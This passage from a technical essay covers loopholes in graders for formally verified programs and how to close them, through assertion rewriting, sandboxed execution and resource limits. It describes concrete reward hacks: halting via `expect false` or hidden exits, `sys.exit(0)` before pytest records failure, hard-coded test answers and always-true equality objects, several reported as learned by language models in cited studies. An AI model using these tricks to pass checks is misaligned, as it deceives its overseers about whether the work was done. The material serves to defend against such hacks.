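|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `expect`, `:- expect` | `{:extern}`, `{:verify false}` |
| Verus | `exit`, `abort`, `panic!` | `external_body`, `assume_specification` |
| Lean | `throw`, `IO.Process.exit`, sometimes `panic!` | `@[extern]`, `@[implemented_by]` |
| SPARK | `raise`, `OS_Exit` | bodies with `SPARK_Mode => Off` |

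Lean's `@[implemented_by]` attribute tells the compiler to run another function in place of the one in the theorem. A submission could prove a theorem about a correct square root function while the compiled program calls one that panics. This saves the model little work, because it still has to write and verify the correct function, but people would run a program that the proof doesn't cover.

The supplied files can contain an opening too. Suppose the grader provides a small convenience method:

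```dafny
method Require(b: bool)
  ensures b
{
  expect b;
}
```

A submission can call `Require(false)` and return anything. A check that detects only new constructs would accept this, because the `expect` was already in the grader's library. The grader can prevent this by adding `requires b` to `Require`, so that callers must prove the condition. It should check its library for other such methods before accepting submissions.

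### What published graders check

The published graders mostly check for ways to make the verifier accept something false. A list of banned constructs drawn up for that purpose can easily omit halting statements, because the verifier's verdict on a program that contains one is still correct as a statement of partial correctness.

Bursuc and colleagues describe a script that looks for cheating patterns in the generated blocks. Their examples include `assume(false)`, `sorry`, changed postconditions, code copied from the specification and the comment trick, but no halting statement. They do not print the full list of patterns, so it is unclear whether the script rejects `expect`.

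Their prompts go further than these examples. The Verus prompt forbids `assume`, `unimplemented!()` and "other verification shortcuts". `unimplemented!()` is a Rust macro that halts the program by panicking, but the prompt does not mention `panic!` or `exit`. The Dafny prompt forbids `assume` and `{:axiom}` but does not mention `expect`. The model may also ignore the prompt or read "other verification shortcuts" narrowly.

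Bursuc and colleagues also inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and data source, or 40 across Dafny's eight sources. They found no cheating beyond what their checks had already caught, but finding none in 40 solutions is compatible with a true rate of missed cheating of up to about 7%.

The audit by Ma and colleagues covers three families of constructs: unchecked assumptions, statements or bodies accepted without proof, and directives that exclude code from verification. Dafny's `expect` fits none of these, because the program checks the condition at run time and the verifier still processes the method. A hidden exit in a trusted body falls into the second family. The researchers plan to release the audit's code on publication, which should show whether its Dafny list includes `expect`.

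Banerjee and colleagues check for code changes differently. In their task, the program already exists and the model only adds annotations. Their tool uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the submission and requires the remaining code to be identical to the original. This would catch, for example, a model that changes `b := a+1` to `b := a` to make a proof easier.

This comparison catches an added `expect` only if the tool classifies it as executable code. The `expect` would then remain after the stripping, and the comparison would fail. If the tool treated it as an annotation, like the similar `assert`, the stripping would remove it and the submission would pass. Banerjee and colleagues give invariants and assertions as examples of annotations, which leaves it unclear how their tool classifies `expect`. A grader that copies their method should classify `expect` as code, because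 the compiler does.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a related task in which the model writes the specification for an existing Dafny program. The model must leave the signature and body unchanged, so the same question about `expect` arises.

Strelbytska and colleagues have the strongest protection against exits, although they do not list specific exit calls. Their check requires all executable code to stay the same and lets the model add only proofs and specifications, which Verus removes before compilation. An added exit call would therefore fail the check. They also reject any new `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` or `axiom`.

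| Grader | What has to stay unchanged | Does the description cover an added halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | everything outside the gaps | only `unimplemented!()`, in a prompt |
| Ma and colleagues | the specification | only inside trusted bodies |
| Banerjee and colleagues | all code except annotations | yes, if `expect` counts as code |
| Strelbytska and colleagues | the specification and all executable code | yes |

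The last two graders can require unchanged code because the model does not write the program. If the model does have to write it, the grader has no original body to compare it with, so it needs a list of forbidden constructs or another way to handle `expect`.

Strelbytska and colleagues also protect the check itself. Their proving agent, reviewing agent and the scripts that accept proofs each run under a separate account on the computer. The proving agent cannot edit the checks or record its own approval. Each approval applies to one exact version of the files, so an agent cannot pass the check with one file and deliver another.

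### Putting an assertion before each run-time check

Instead of banning `expect`, a grader can insert `assert P` immediately before every `expect P` and verify the result. The run-time check stays in the program, but the author now has to prove that it never fails.

The weakest-precondition rules show why this works. Let S be the rest of the program. An `assert P` contributes "P and", while an `expect P` contributes "P implies":

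| Code | Weakest precondition | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| `expect P; S` | P implies wp(S) | P implies wp(S) |
| `assert P; expect P; S` | P and (P implies wp(S)) | P and wp(S) |
| `expect P; assert P; S` | P implies (P and wp(S)) | P implies wp(S) |

An assertion of P placed before the run-time check gives the total-correctness rule for that check, but it has no effect if placed afterwards, because the verifier has already assumed P. A grader should therefore insert the assertions itself, so that the model can't put them after the checks.

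For the empty square root, the rewritten body begins with `assert false; expect false;`, and Dafny reports that the assertion might not hold. The program that guesses n / 2 and checks its guess also fails verification, because for n = 1 the guess is 0 and the assertion would require 1 < 1.

The form `:- expect` needs one more step. A statement such as `x :- expect F(y);` calls F and halts if the result represents a failure. The grader can expand it as follows:

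```dafny
var t := F(y);
assert !t.IsFailure();
expect !t.IsFailure();
x := t.Extract();
```

The corresponding rewrite for a direct exit call or a `raise` puts `assert false` in front of it, so the author has to prove that no run reaches that point. This works for tasks where every permitted input has an answer, but it would be wrong for the SPARK parser, where a correct solution has to raise an exception on "4x". For that task, the grader should leave `raise` unchanged and use the exceptional postconditions to determine when it is legitimate.

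The rewrite has to cover every helper the model added, including `Stop`, where the inserted assertion fails. The ban on unproved assumptions also has to stay, because an earlier `assume false`, or an earlier call to a trusted function whose postcondition is `false`, would make every inserted assertion trivial to prove.

After a failed assertion, Dafny continues as if the condition were true, so `assert false` produces one error and makes everything after it provable. In an episode from Ma and colleagues, an honest submission whose only error was an unproved assertion received the highest score available for an incomplete proof. An empty program with an inserted `assert false` might score equally well. A grader that gives partial credit should give none to a submission in which an inserted assertion fails.

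### Rejecting honest defensive code

Programmers often add run-time checks to verified code for good reasons. Consider a method that reads an array element:

```dafny
method Get(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (v: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures v == a[i]
{
  expect 0 <= i < a.Length, "index out of range";
  return a[i];
}
```

Dafny proves that verified callers never violate the precondition. But code in another language might call the compiled method with a bad index, in which case the `expect` stops the program with a clear message. A ban would reject this method even though it returns the right element for every permitted input. The rewrite would accept it, because the inserted assertion follows from the precondition.

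The rewrite still rejects some honest code. For example, a wrapper around an external random number generator may use `expect r < n` because nothing is known about the generator's result. This condition can't be proved, so the grader would have to supply such wrappers as trusted code. A model may also leave in its submission a test that computes the square root of 10 and contains `expect r == 3`. That condition follows from the postcondition, but the solver may need help to prove it. The grader can avoid this problem by removing test methods that the main program never calls.

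Strict comparison has a similar cost. In the task about odd numbers, the model's first attempt replaced the supplied `for` loop with a `while` loop. The audit rejected the change because the task allowed only new annotations, even though a program can express the same computation either way. (That attempt also had errors in its proof.)

A false rejection does less harm if the model can respond to it. Bursuc and colleagues return the script's error messages to the model and normally allow five attempts per task. Ma and colleagues let the model run the audit before it submits. An honest model that wrote an unnecessary `expect` can then delete it or prove its condition. The same feedback helps a dishonest model find the limits of a forbidden list, as the episode with `assume` suggests. The rewrite reveals much less, because the error message only identifies a condition the model still has to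 prove.

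## Running verified code on concrete inputs

Hoare accepted that some failures would be left to the implementation, which would give a warning when it had to abandon a run. A grader gets that warning only if it runs the program. If it does, the grader also doesn't need to list every construct that can halt a program, because an `expect` statement, a hidden exit call and any newer construct that halts the program all leave the run without a result. Unlike a proof, which covers every permitted input, a run covers only one.

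The grader carries out differential execution in five steps:

1. Generate inputs that satisfy the precondition.
2. Compile the exact file that the verifier accepted.
3. Run the compiled program on each input in an isolated process, with a time limit.
4. Require the call to return normally.
5. Check the result with a test oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is right for a given input.

The empty square root program with `expect false` fails at step 4 on every input. The program that guesses n / 2 and checks its guess passes for n = 4 but fails for n = 1.

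### Preparing the inputs and the program

A correct program may do anything on an input that the precondition excludes, so an abort there doesn't show that the program is wrong. The simplest generator draws random inputs and discards those that violate the precondition, which works if most inputs are permitted. If the precondition requires a sorted array, however, a random array of ten different numbers satisfies it on average only once in 3,628,800 draws, so the generator should sort the array itself. The SPARK parser's precondition allows every string, but random strings almost never consist of digits alone, so the generator has to construct valid numbers.

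Testing a different file from the one the verifier accepted can give a misleading result. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) turned 500 real issues from Python projects into verification tasks, each with a formal specification and tests from the original project that the model never sees. They trained a model on some of these tasks and, in one experiment, asked it for both a verified program in Nagini and a separate patch for the repository. The verifier checked only the Nagini program, and the tests ran the patch. In the run with the best patches, full verification on held-out tasks peaked at 88.1%, while the share of patches that passed the tests peaked at 72.5%.

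Emergence AI's *VCG*, a system that turns plain-English requests into Python packages, avoids this split for its verified components by compiling the proven Dafny code to Python and shipping the result. The proof therefore applies to the shipped code as long as Dafny's compiler and run-time library are correct. A grader can likewise compile the submitted file and ignore any executable that comes with it.

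Translating the program by hand or with a model is riskier. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues compare their verified reference programs with the real repository code, they can run the Nagini versions directly because Nagini verifies Python. For Velvet and Lean, they run a Python translation written by an agent, which they call the weakest link in their guarantee. A translation can also remove an abort, for example if the translator omits a run-time check that looks redundant.

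Test results also depend on the run's settings. The Lean function that reads one position past the end of an array fails its first test if the grader sets `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC`, but returns the correct sum every time without it.

### An exit code of zero

When a process ends, it returns a number to whatever started it, and zero conventionally means success. A test script that checks only this number will accept a program that exits with zero before the tests finish.

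Language models have learned to exploit this. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on 1,461 competition problems. The reward came mainly from pytest, a Python testing tool, which ran the submitted code inside the pytest process. A submission could therefore call `sys.exit(0)`, or an equivalent, before pytest recorded a failure. In one setting, the models first trained on synthetic documents about test environments, and the reinforcement learning prompts did not mention cheating. All four models learned to cheat, and two of them, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly used the exit call.

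They took the exit call and two other tricks from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated that study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Both of their Olmo models learned to game the tests after training on similar documents, while two GPT-OSS models did so only when the prompt described the tricks.

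None of these tasks involved proofs, but the remedy also applies to verified code. To audit their results, Hu and colleagues used a stricter evaluator that calls the submitted function in an isolated process and compares each returned value with the expected one. If the process ends early, there is no value to compare, and the test fails.

For the integer square root, a harness along these lines could look like this:

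```python
def run_one(program, n):
    try:
        run = subprocess.run([program, str(n)], timeout=10,
                             capture_output=True, text=True)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return "timeout"
    if run.returncode != 0:
        return "abort"
    try:
        r = int(run.stdout)
    except ValueError:
        return "no result"
    if r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1):
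        return "pass"
    return "wrong result"
```

Here `program` is the compiled submission plus a driver, a few lines of the grader's code that call `Isqrt` on n and print the returned number. A program that calls `exit(0)` prints nothing, so the harness reports "no result", and only "pass" earns credit.

The comparison takes place in the grader's process, which also defeats another trick from the same study. A Python submission can return an object whose equality method always returns true, so a test that checks whether the result equals 3 will pass. Printing the value and comparing the output in the grader's process prevents that method from affecting the comparison.

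A submission that can print might print the right answer and exit before the function returns. The driver can guard against this by printing a token after the call returns. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, used such a token in a Python harness, where a run fails if the token doesn't appear after the tests, even if the program exits normally. Fetanat warns that this is not a security boundary against adversarial code, since the submission and the test code share a process. Using a fresh random token for each run makes forgery harder. The grader should also keep expected answers out of the isolated process and use its source check to deny submissions access to files and the driver.

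### Choosing an oracle

Every natural number has exactly one integer square root, so the grader can either compare the result with that of a trusted reference program or evaluate the postcondition. But a function that has to find a factor of 91 may return 7 or 13. If the reference program returns 7, a plain comparison would wrongly reject 13. When a specification allows several answers, the grader should evaluate the postcondition on the program's result. In this example, it would check that 13 lies between 1 and 91 and divides 91.

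Specifications are written for a verifier, and many can't be run as written. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) extends a Verus mechanism called `exec_spec`, which compiles a specification into a Rust function that returns true or false. The original mechanism handled simple types and conditions over a single variable, such as "for every i from 0 to n". The extension adds sets, maps and conditions over several variables. The ranges must still be bounded, because the compiled function can only try a finite set of values. The extension also drops the proof that the compiled function matches the specification, because this proof could fail even when the function was good enough for testing.

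Their project tests specifications rather than programs. A model writes a specification for each of 581 tasks from the competition site Codeforces, and the specification is checked against inputs and outputs already known to be right or wrong. A grader can do the reverse by freezing the specification and using the compiled check to judge the program's output. For at least 86% of the tasks, some model wrote a specification that compiled and passed all the tests, so most specifications of this kind can probably run. A postcondition that depends on ghost values cannot run, so the grader needs a reference program in that case.

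It may seem pointless to evaluate a postcondition that the verifier has already proved. Against aborts it adds nothing, since a normal return is all the grader needs to see. It does catch cases where the proof was wrong or does not apply to the compiled code:

| What the grader requires | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| a normal return within the time limit | aborts and endless loops |
| a result that satisfies the postcondition | also hidden assumptions, false contracts on trusted code, compiler bugs |
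| the same result as a reference program | also postconditions that are too weak |

An executable postcondition has the same gaps as the original postcondition. For example, a `To_Natural` function that always reports failure passes a check based on the weak contract. Comparing its output with that of a reference program, which returns 42 for the string "42", exposes the problem.

When a task allows several answers, the grader can combine the two oracles. The reference program determines whether an answer exists, and the postcondition determines whether the submitted answer is right. For 91, the reference finds a factor, so "none" fails while 7 and 13 both pass. If the test inputs are small, the reference can be slow, such as a loop that tries every number.

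If the contract permits exceptions, the driver must catch them and print their names so that the oracle can check the exceptional postcondition. In SPARK, the grader must write these checks itself because the compiler ignores `Exceptional_Cases`.

Asking a language model to read the code uses fewer resources than running it, but is much less reliable. In an experiment by Fetanat, two trained models produced mostly invalid Python for unknown reasons, with errors such as surplus brackets. A larger model judging the answers approved 60.56% of the invalid ones from one of these models. When the harness ran the experiment's 70,239 invalid answers, none passed. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that a model judging its own specifications approved 49 of 191 that a concrete test had already shown to contain an error.

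### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a program aborts on a share p of the inputs that the grader might draw. One random test misses the problem with probability 1 - p. If the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 - p)^n, so the chance of catching it is

> 1 - (1 - p)^n

To reach 95%, (1 - p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p). For small p, this is roughly 3 / p.

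| Share of inputs that abort | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| about 1 in 33,000 | about 98,000 |
| 1 in 2^32 | about 12.9 billion |

The row for 1 in 33,000 is for the 32-bit square root program that overflows near the top of its range. Verus rejects that program, but a grader relying on random tests would need almost 100,000 of them to find the bug with reasonable confidence. Ma, Mikek and colleagues compare each reference program with the repository code on a similar number of generated inputs, at least 100,000.

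The last row describes a program that aborts on a single 32-bit value. A set of 100,000 random tests has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require three times as many random tests as there are values, so trying every value once is better. At a million calls per second, this takes 72 minutes if each process handles many inputs. Trying every 64-bit value at the same rate would take more than half a million years.

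These numbers depend on how the grader draws its inputs. A program that aborts on empty arrays has p = 0 if the generator never produces one, so no number of tests will expose the abort.

In training, a 95% chance of detection may not be enough, because one in twenty cheating programs would still earn a reward. For p = 0.01, raising the chance to 99.9% takes 688 tests. The inputs should also change between submissions, because a cheating program that passes a fixed set once will pass it every time.

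Fixed inputs cause a worse problem if the model knows or can guess them. This body of the square root method passes verification:

```dafny
  if n == 10 { return 3; }
  if n == 99 { return 9; }
  expect false;
```

A verified program that returns the right answer for 10 and 99 and aborts on everything else passes the tests too if those are the grader's only test inputs. Bursuc and colleagues withhold unit tests from the model for this reason, since a model that sees them can easily write code that passes them all. This happened in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where both Qwen models passed some problems even under the strict evaluator, mainly by hard-coding the test cases.

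### Boundary inputs, solvers and coverage

Random inputs rarely hit the edges of a range, where programs often fail. For the square root, a grader should always include 0, 1, a few perfect squares, the numbers just below them, and the largest value the type can hold. The largest 32-bit value exposes the overflow in a single run. For arrays, the usual test cases are an empty array, an array with one element, and an array whose elements are all equal.

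Boundary inputs are especially useful for catching aborts that a model inserts to avoid part of a proof. If the model cannot prove the empty-array case, it can add `expect a.Length > 0` and solve the other cases without a loophole. Almost every random array would pass, but an empty array would trigger the abort.

Another source of inputs is Codeforces, where competitors can submit "hacks", inputs designed to make someone else's accepted solution fail. Agarwal and colleagues collected hacks to test specifications. With only valid inputs and correct outputs as tests, 76.6% of the specifications by gpt5.3-codex passed. After they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, most of which came from hacks, only 57.8% did. They also found that each additional test contributes less, because new tests increasingly reveal the same failures as existing ones.

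A solver can find inputs that reach a particular part of the code. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* (Fedchin, Dean and colleagues) describes DTest, a tool from Amazon and two universities that uses Dafny's verifier for this. DTest inserts `assert false` at some point in the translated program and runs the verifier. The proof fails if some input reaches that point, and the verifier's counterexample describes such an input. DTest turns the counterexample into a test, with the method's postcondition as the oracle, and repeats this for each part of the program that earlier tests have not reached.

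One example function compares two byte sequences in dictionary order, starting from a given position. To reach the branch where the current bytes are equal, the solver produced the sequences [0, 133, 188] and [0, 133, 187] and the position 1. The generated test calls the function with these values and checks the postcondition with an `expect` statement in the compiled C# program.

The tests DTest generated for a Dafny utility library executed 79% of the statements and 84% of the branches in the compiled code. Its tests for the Dafny part of Amazon's encryption software executed 62% of the statements and 58% of the branches. That software's developers aimed for 80% of statements and 35% of branches with their handwritten tests.

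DTest was meant for programs written in good faith, so a grader that used it unchanged could miss the aborts it needs to find. The verifier assumes the condition of an `expect`, so if the inserted `assert false` comes after one, the solver looks only for inputs that satisfy the condition. For the program that guesses n / 2, it would propose 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the only inputs on which the program works. The grader has to insert its assertion before the `expect`, or have the solver look for an input that violates the condition.

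The rewrite from the previous section puts `assert P` in front of `expect P`. When the assertion fails to verify, the solver can often supply a concrete input, and the grader can run the original program on it. If the program aborts, the grader has confirmed a real failure. If it doesn't, the author may have left the proof incomplete, because the solver uses only the invariants of loops and the contracts of other methods.

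The same technique provides an easy check for the simplest cheats. The grader inserts `assert false` before every normal return. If the verifier proves all of these assertions, it treats every normal return as unreachable on permitted inputs, and the grader should reject the program. This catches `expect false`, `assume false` and a call to a helper whose postcondition is "false". It misses the program that guesses n / 2, because some inputs do reach a return.

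Coverage is a weak measure for detecting aborts. The guessing program has no branches in its source, so a single test with n = 4 executes every statement and passes. Low coverage is more informative because it shows that whole sections of the code have never run and that the grader needs other inputs.

### Correct programs without a proof

Some misuse of `expect` never shows up in a test, however many inputs the grader tries:

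```dafny
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
    decreases n - r * r
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
  expect r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1);
```

This is the honest square root program without its loop invariant. The final `expect` supplies the postcondition, so the model no longer has to prove it. The program returns the right answer on every input, and p is 0.

Users of this program lose nothing, but the grader has rewarded the model for a proof it did not write. The next such program might contain a rare bug that verification would not reveal. If a grader accepts `expect` and relies on tests to catch abuse, its verdict is only as reliable as the tests. The grader needs the ban or the rewrite to establish that the model has proved the postcondition.

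### Test results for verified programs

Few projects have run tests on programs that had already passed a verifier, and those that did were mostly looking for weak specifications.

Some of the Lean tasks assembled by Bursuc and colleagues come with unit tests, intended as an additional check after verification. They did not run these tests in their experiments on FVAPPS, a set of 4,006 Lean tasks, of which at least one model solved 41.8%. Skipping the tests matters because the FVAPPS specifications are weaker than those of the other tasks and allow more trivial solutions. Even in a sample of successful solutions they inspected from their other sources and languages, about 9% had specifications that were too weak.

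Before accepting a component, Emergence AI runs its compiled Python on example cases in a step called the example gate. A verified component that fails these cases does not pass. The company tried several such additions, kept this one, and dropped another that reduced the number of correct programs.

It also reports how the finished programs failed on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 1,055 competition problems with hidden tests:

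| Outcome | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| passed | 66.9% |
| runtime error | about 12% |
| timeout | about 10% |
| wrong output | about 3% |
| crash of the test harness or missing program | about 8% |

Among the programs that ran and failed, runtime errors and timeouts were about seven times as common as wrong answers. This is what we would expect if verification removed wrong results but not aborts. However, the figures are the vendor's own and do not separate verified from unverified programs. Dafny had verified the main function for 85% of the problems. If the same share held for individual samples, the unverified ones could account for at most 15 of the 22 percentage points. The rest could still come from unverified helpers, slow code or input handling. The company has announced a technical paper, which may separate these causes.

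On HumanEval, an older set of 164 problems, 94.4% of the samples passed the original tests, but only 81.3% passed a suite about 80 times as large. The models had written the specifications themselves, so a program could satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing. Emergence AI considers this the main reason its system scored 14 to 16 points below the same model without verification on three of its test suites.

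SWE-Proof provides the best comparison of tests and proofs. Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the withheld tests for 85.0% of the 500 issues. Ma, Mikek and colleagues then had other agents look for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the known correct one. A new test counted only if the correct patch passed it and the model's patch failed. The new tests ruled out nearly a third of the patches that had passed, lowering the pass rate to 58.2%.

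When the model received a correct formal specification, it passed the withheld tests on about 95% of the issues. Also requiring a proof and agreement between the proved program and the patch lowered this rate by only 0.9 points on average, so tests and proofs mostly agreed. None of these figures counts aborts separately.

### Failures that are the harness's fault

A test harness can also reject correct programs. Fetanat used a set of Python problems whose tests call a function by a name the problem text doesn't mention. One model solved 12.45% of the problems in up to 128 attempts each. In a new run with the names supplied, it solved 79.38%. A frozen signature prevents this mistake in verified tasks, but the driver can still misread an input or print a result in the wrong format. Before using a harness, the grader's developers should run it on a known correct solution for every task.

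Time limits need similar care, because a timeout does not prove that a program loops forever. The honest square root program in Dafny counts up from zero, so it needs a billion passes for n = 10^18. The grader can choose smaller inputs or state in the task how fast the program has to be. Running out of memory is also ambiguous, since the cause could be the code or the machine.

Harness crashes, which contributed to the 8% in the LiveCodeBench results, warrant a rerun on a clean machine. If the rerun also yields no result, the submission should earn no credit, because a model could otherwise learn to crash the harness.

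## Aborts caused by memory, stack and compilation

A verified program with no exit call, no `expect` and no gap in its proof can still crash if the machine runs out of memory or stack. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus assume that every allocation succeeds, that calls can nest to any depth, and that the compiler and run-time library are correct. A source-level proof of total correctness therefore guarantees a result only if the machine has enough resources and the compiler translates the program correctly.

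### A total square root that overflows the stack

Here is a recursive solution to the integer square root task:

```dafny
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
  decreases n
{
  if n == 0 { return 0; }
  var s := Isqrt(n - 1);
  if (s + 1) * (s + 1) <= n { r := s + 1; } else { r := s; }
}
```

The method is totally correct. It computes the root of n - 1, then adds 1 if n is a perfect square. The argument falls by one with each call, so the recursion ends, and the method contains no run-time check that could fail.

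For n = 1,000,000, however, the program has 1,000,001 unfinished calls at its deepest point. Each call occupies a frame on the stack, a region of memory with a fixed maximum size, often 8 MB on Linux. If each frame takes 100 bytes, the calls need about 100 MB and the program crashes. With frames of that size and an 8 MB stack, it crashes for every n above about 84,000.

Another recursive solution computes the square root of n / 4, doubles it, and adds 1 if necessary. It needs only 11 nested calls when n is a million and 31 when n is 10^18. Dafny's proof obligations don't favour either version. A real call includes a hidden check that the stack has room, and the total-correctness rule for run-time checks would require a proof that this check succeeds, but the verifier leaves the check out of its model.

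### The early exit in CakeML's theorem

A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source program. CakeML is such a compiler for a language in the ML family, and its correctness theorem explicitly lets compiled code stop early when it runs out of resources. Simplified, the theorem has this form:

```
machine_sem (compile prog) ⊆ extend_with_resource_limit (source_sem prog)
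```

A behaviour consists of a run's input and output events and how the run ends. `source_sem` gives the behaviours of the source program, and `machine_sem` gives those of the machine code. For each source behaviour, `extend_with_resource_limit` adds behaviours that contain any initial part of the same events and end with `Resource_limit_hit`.

Suppose a program prints 3, the integer square root of 10, as a single output event and then ends. The source program has one behaviour, but the theorem permits three for the machine code: it can print 3 and end normally, print 3 and then abort, or abort before printing. Machine code that always aborts before any event therefore satisfies the theorem for this and every other source program, because an empty sequence of events is an initial part of any run.

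Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *The verified CakeML compiler backend* that a trivial compiler whose output always ran out of memory would satisfy their theorem. They therefore want users to complement the theorem by observing that compiled programs do not stop early. Like partial correctness, the theorem rules out wrong output but not missing output. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls the exception for running out of memory an "irritating get-out clause". It is hard to avoid because CakeML's source language sets no limit on the size of lists, arrays or integers, while the machine's memory is finite.

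Compiled CakeML code can stop early for four reasons:

- The heap, the memory for data that outlives a single call, has no room even after garbage collection.
- The stack is full.
- The program tries to create an object too long for its length field.
- The program uses an operation that the target processor lacks, such as a floating-point instruction.

The last of these depends on the compilation target, so the same source program can finish on one processor and stop early on another.

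The clause can also apply to Dafny programs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents a verified translation from Dafny to CakeML, with a correctness theorem that covers only Dafny programs that terminate successfully. CakeML's compiler then produces the machine code, which may still run out of memory.

### Proving that the memory is enough

Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2020), in *Do You Have Space for Dessert?*, removed the early exit for programs that satisfy an extra condition:

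```
is_safe_for_space prog  ⇒  machine_sem (compile prog) = source_sem prog
```

If equality replaces "⊆", the machine code must do everything the source program does, so liveness properties of the source program, such as "the program eventually prints an answer", also hold for the machine code.

The condition comes from a space-cost semantics, a set of rules that track how much memory a program uses. At every allocation, the rules add the requested space to the size of all live data and compare the total with the heap limit. At every call, they compare the stack size with the stack limit. A program is safe for space if no run exceeds either limit. The rules count shared data only once, so a pair of the lists [1, 2] and [0, 1, 2] takes 12 machine words instead of 18 if the second list reuses the first.

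The rules apply to an intermediate form of the program, after most of the optimisations that affect function calls. For example, a simple list-reversing function calls itself and then appends one element, so it appears to need one stack frame per element, but CakeML's compiler rewrites it to use constant stack space. Whether a recursive program crashes can therefore depend on the compiler.

One of the team's example programs prints "y" forever. They proved that its machine code does exactly this when given 56 words of stack and 89 words of heap. The program requests all its memory at the start, so it makes no later request that the operating system could refuse.

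Most of the examples took 8 to 12 person-days each to prove, although none was longer than about 20 lines. *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML's cost semantics* (Gómez Londoño and Myreen, 2021) proposes a new version of the rules intended to make such proofs significantly simpler.

### CompCert's unlimited memory

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has no early-exit clause because its theorem assumes unlimited memory. Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out that compilation can increase a program's stack use, so a program that runs correctly within N bytes may overflow after compilation. In principle, a compiler that gave every call a gigabyte-sized stack frame could satisfy the same theorem. CakeML's theorem permits resource crashes and CompCert's does not model them, so neither rules them out on a real machine.

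In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examine what else CompCert's users have to trust. The compiler assumes that `malloc`, C's allocation function, always succeeds. Real programs often check whether it failed, and an optimisation could in theory delete that check as unnecessary, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none in CompCert that does. Unverified code also generates the instructions that create stack frames. In a fork of CompCert, that code had a bug that affected only functions with very large frames or many parameters.

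Monniaux and Boulmé also show how a false assumption can make a translated program abort. Coq, the proof assistant used to write CompCert, can translate its programs into the language OCaml. Where a proof shows that a branch is impossible, the OCaml code contains an assertion that always fails. Suppose the proof relies on an external function returning at least 3, but the function actually returns 0. The program can then reach the "impossible" branch and abort with an uncaught exception. They prefer this to output that contradicts a proved theorem.

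Several projects have added resource limits to verified compilation:

- Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs*, extend CompCert so that users can prove how much stack a compiled program needs.
- CompCertS, a version of CompCert with finite memory, requires a proof that the source program never runs out of memory and that no compilation step increases its memory use.
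- *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a compiler whose theorem assumes enough stack space, together with a proof that a particular bound is enough.

Finite memory makes some ordinary optimisations hard to justify. Beck, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Phase Infinite/Finite Low-Level Memory Model*, give the example of deleting an unused allocation. If the original program always ran out of memory at that point, the optimised program continues and may do things the original never did. They therefore optimise under unlimited memory, then translate to a finite model in which any operation may run out of memory. This makes the optimisations easier to prove correct but again allows the program to exit early.

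### Stack overflow and failed allocation in Rust

When a Rust program overflows its stack on a major platform, the runtime prints a message and aborts the process instead of panicking. A failed allocation normally has the same effect. Neither abort unwinds the stack, so callers can't catch it, and even a function marked `no_unwind` can abort this way.

Panic-freedom proofs cover neither failure. Verus does not require proofs about free memory or the depth of nested calls. It would accept a Rust version of the recursive square root if the code came with a decreasing measure and proofs that the arithmetic cannot overflow.

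Code can request memory through `try_reserve`, which returns an error if the allocation fails. This does not help if the operating system grants more memory than it has, because the process may then die later, when it tries to use that memory. Monniaux and Boulmé exclude this case from their analysis because the operating system has failed to provide memory it granted.

### Unbounded integers in Dafny

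A compiled Dafny program represents the unbounded types `int` and `nat` with a big-integer library. Their arithmetic doesn't wrap around, but large numbers take up more memory. This loop makes only 40 passes:

```dafny
  var x := 2;
  for i := 0 to 40 { x := x * x; }
```

The result is 2^(2^40), which takes more than a trillion bits, or 128 GiB, to store. Dafny accepts the loop because it clearly ends. When compiled to Java, the program fails sooner because the 31st squaring exceeds the range of the `BigInteger` class and raises an exception.

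A grader can use a bounded integer type in the frozen signature, which forces the author to prove that values of that type stay in range. A submission can still use `int` for its local variables, so the grader also needs a memory limit.

### Separate verdicts for resource failures

The task description should state the memory limit, the stack limit and the largest input the grader will run. For the square root, these might be 512 MB, 8 MB and n = 1,000,000. An author who knows these numbers can see that recursion on n - 1 is unsuitable, and a single run on the largest input exposes the problem. The input limit should not become a precondition, because the proof would then cover only inputs up to a million.

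The grader should also record resource failures separately from explicit aborts, because an author chooses to abort explicitly, but even a program written in good faith can run out of stack. The way the process ends may not distinguish them, since on Linux a Rust program ends with the same signal whether it overflows its stack, fails to allocate memory or calls `std::process::abort`. The error message is not reliable evidence either, because a submission could print the same text before aborting.

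A rerun with larger limits gives better evidence. With a 128 MB stack, the recursive square root returns the right answer for a million, while a program that calls `abort` still returns nothing. The grader can also measure memory use from outside the process:

| First run | Rerun with larger limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
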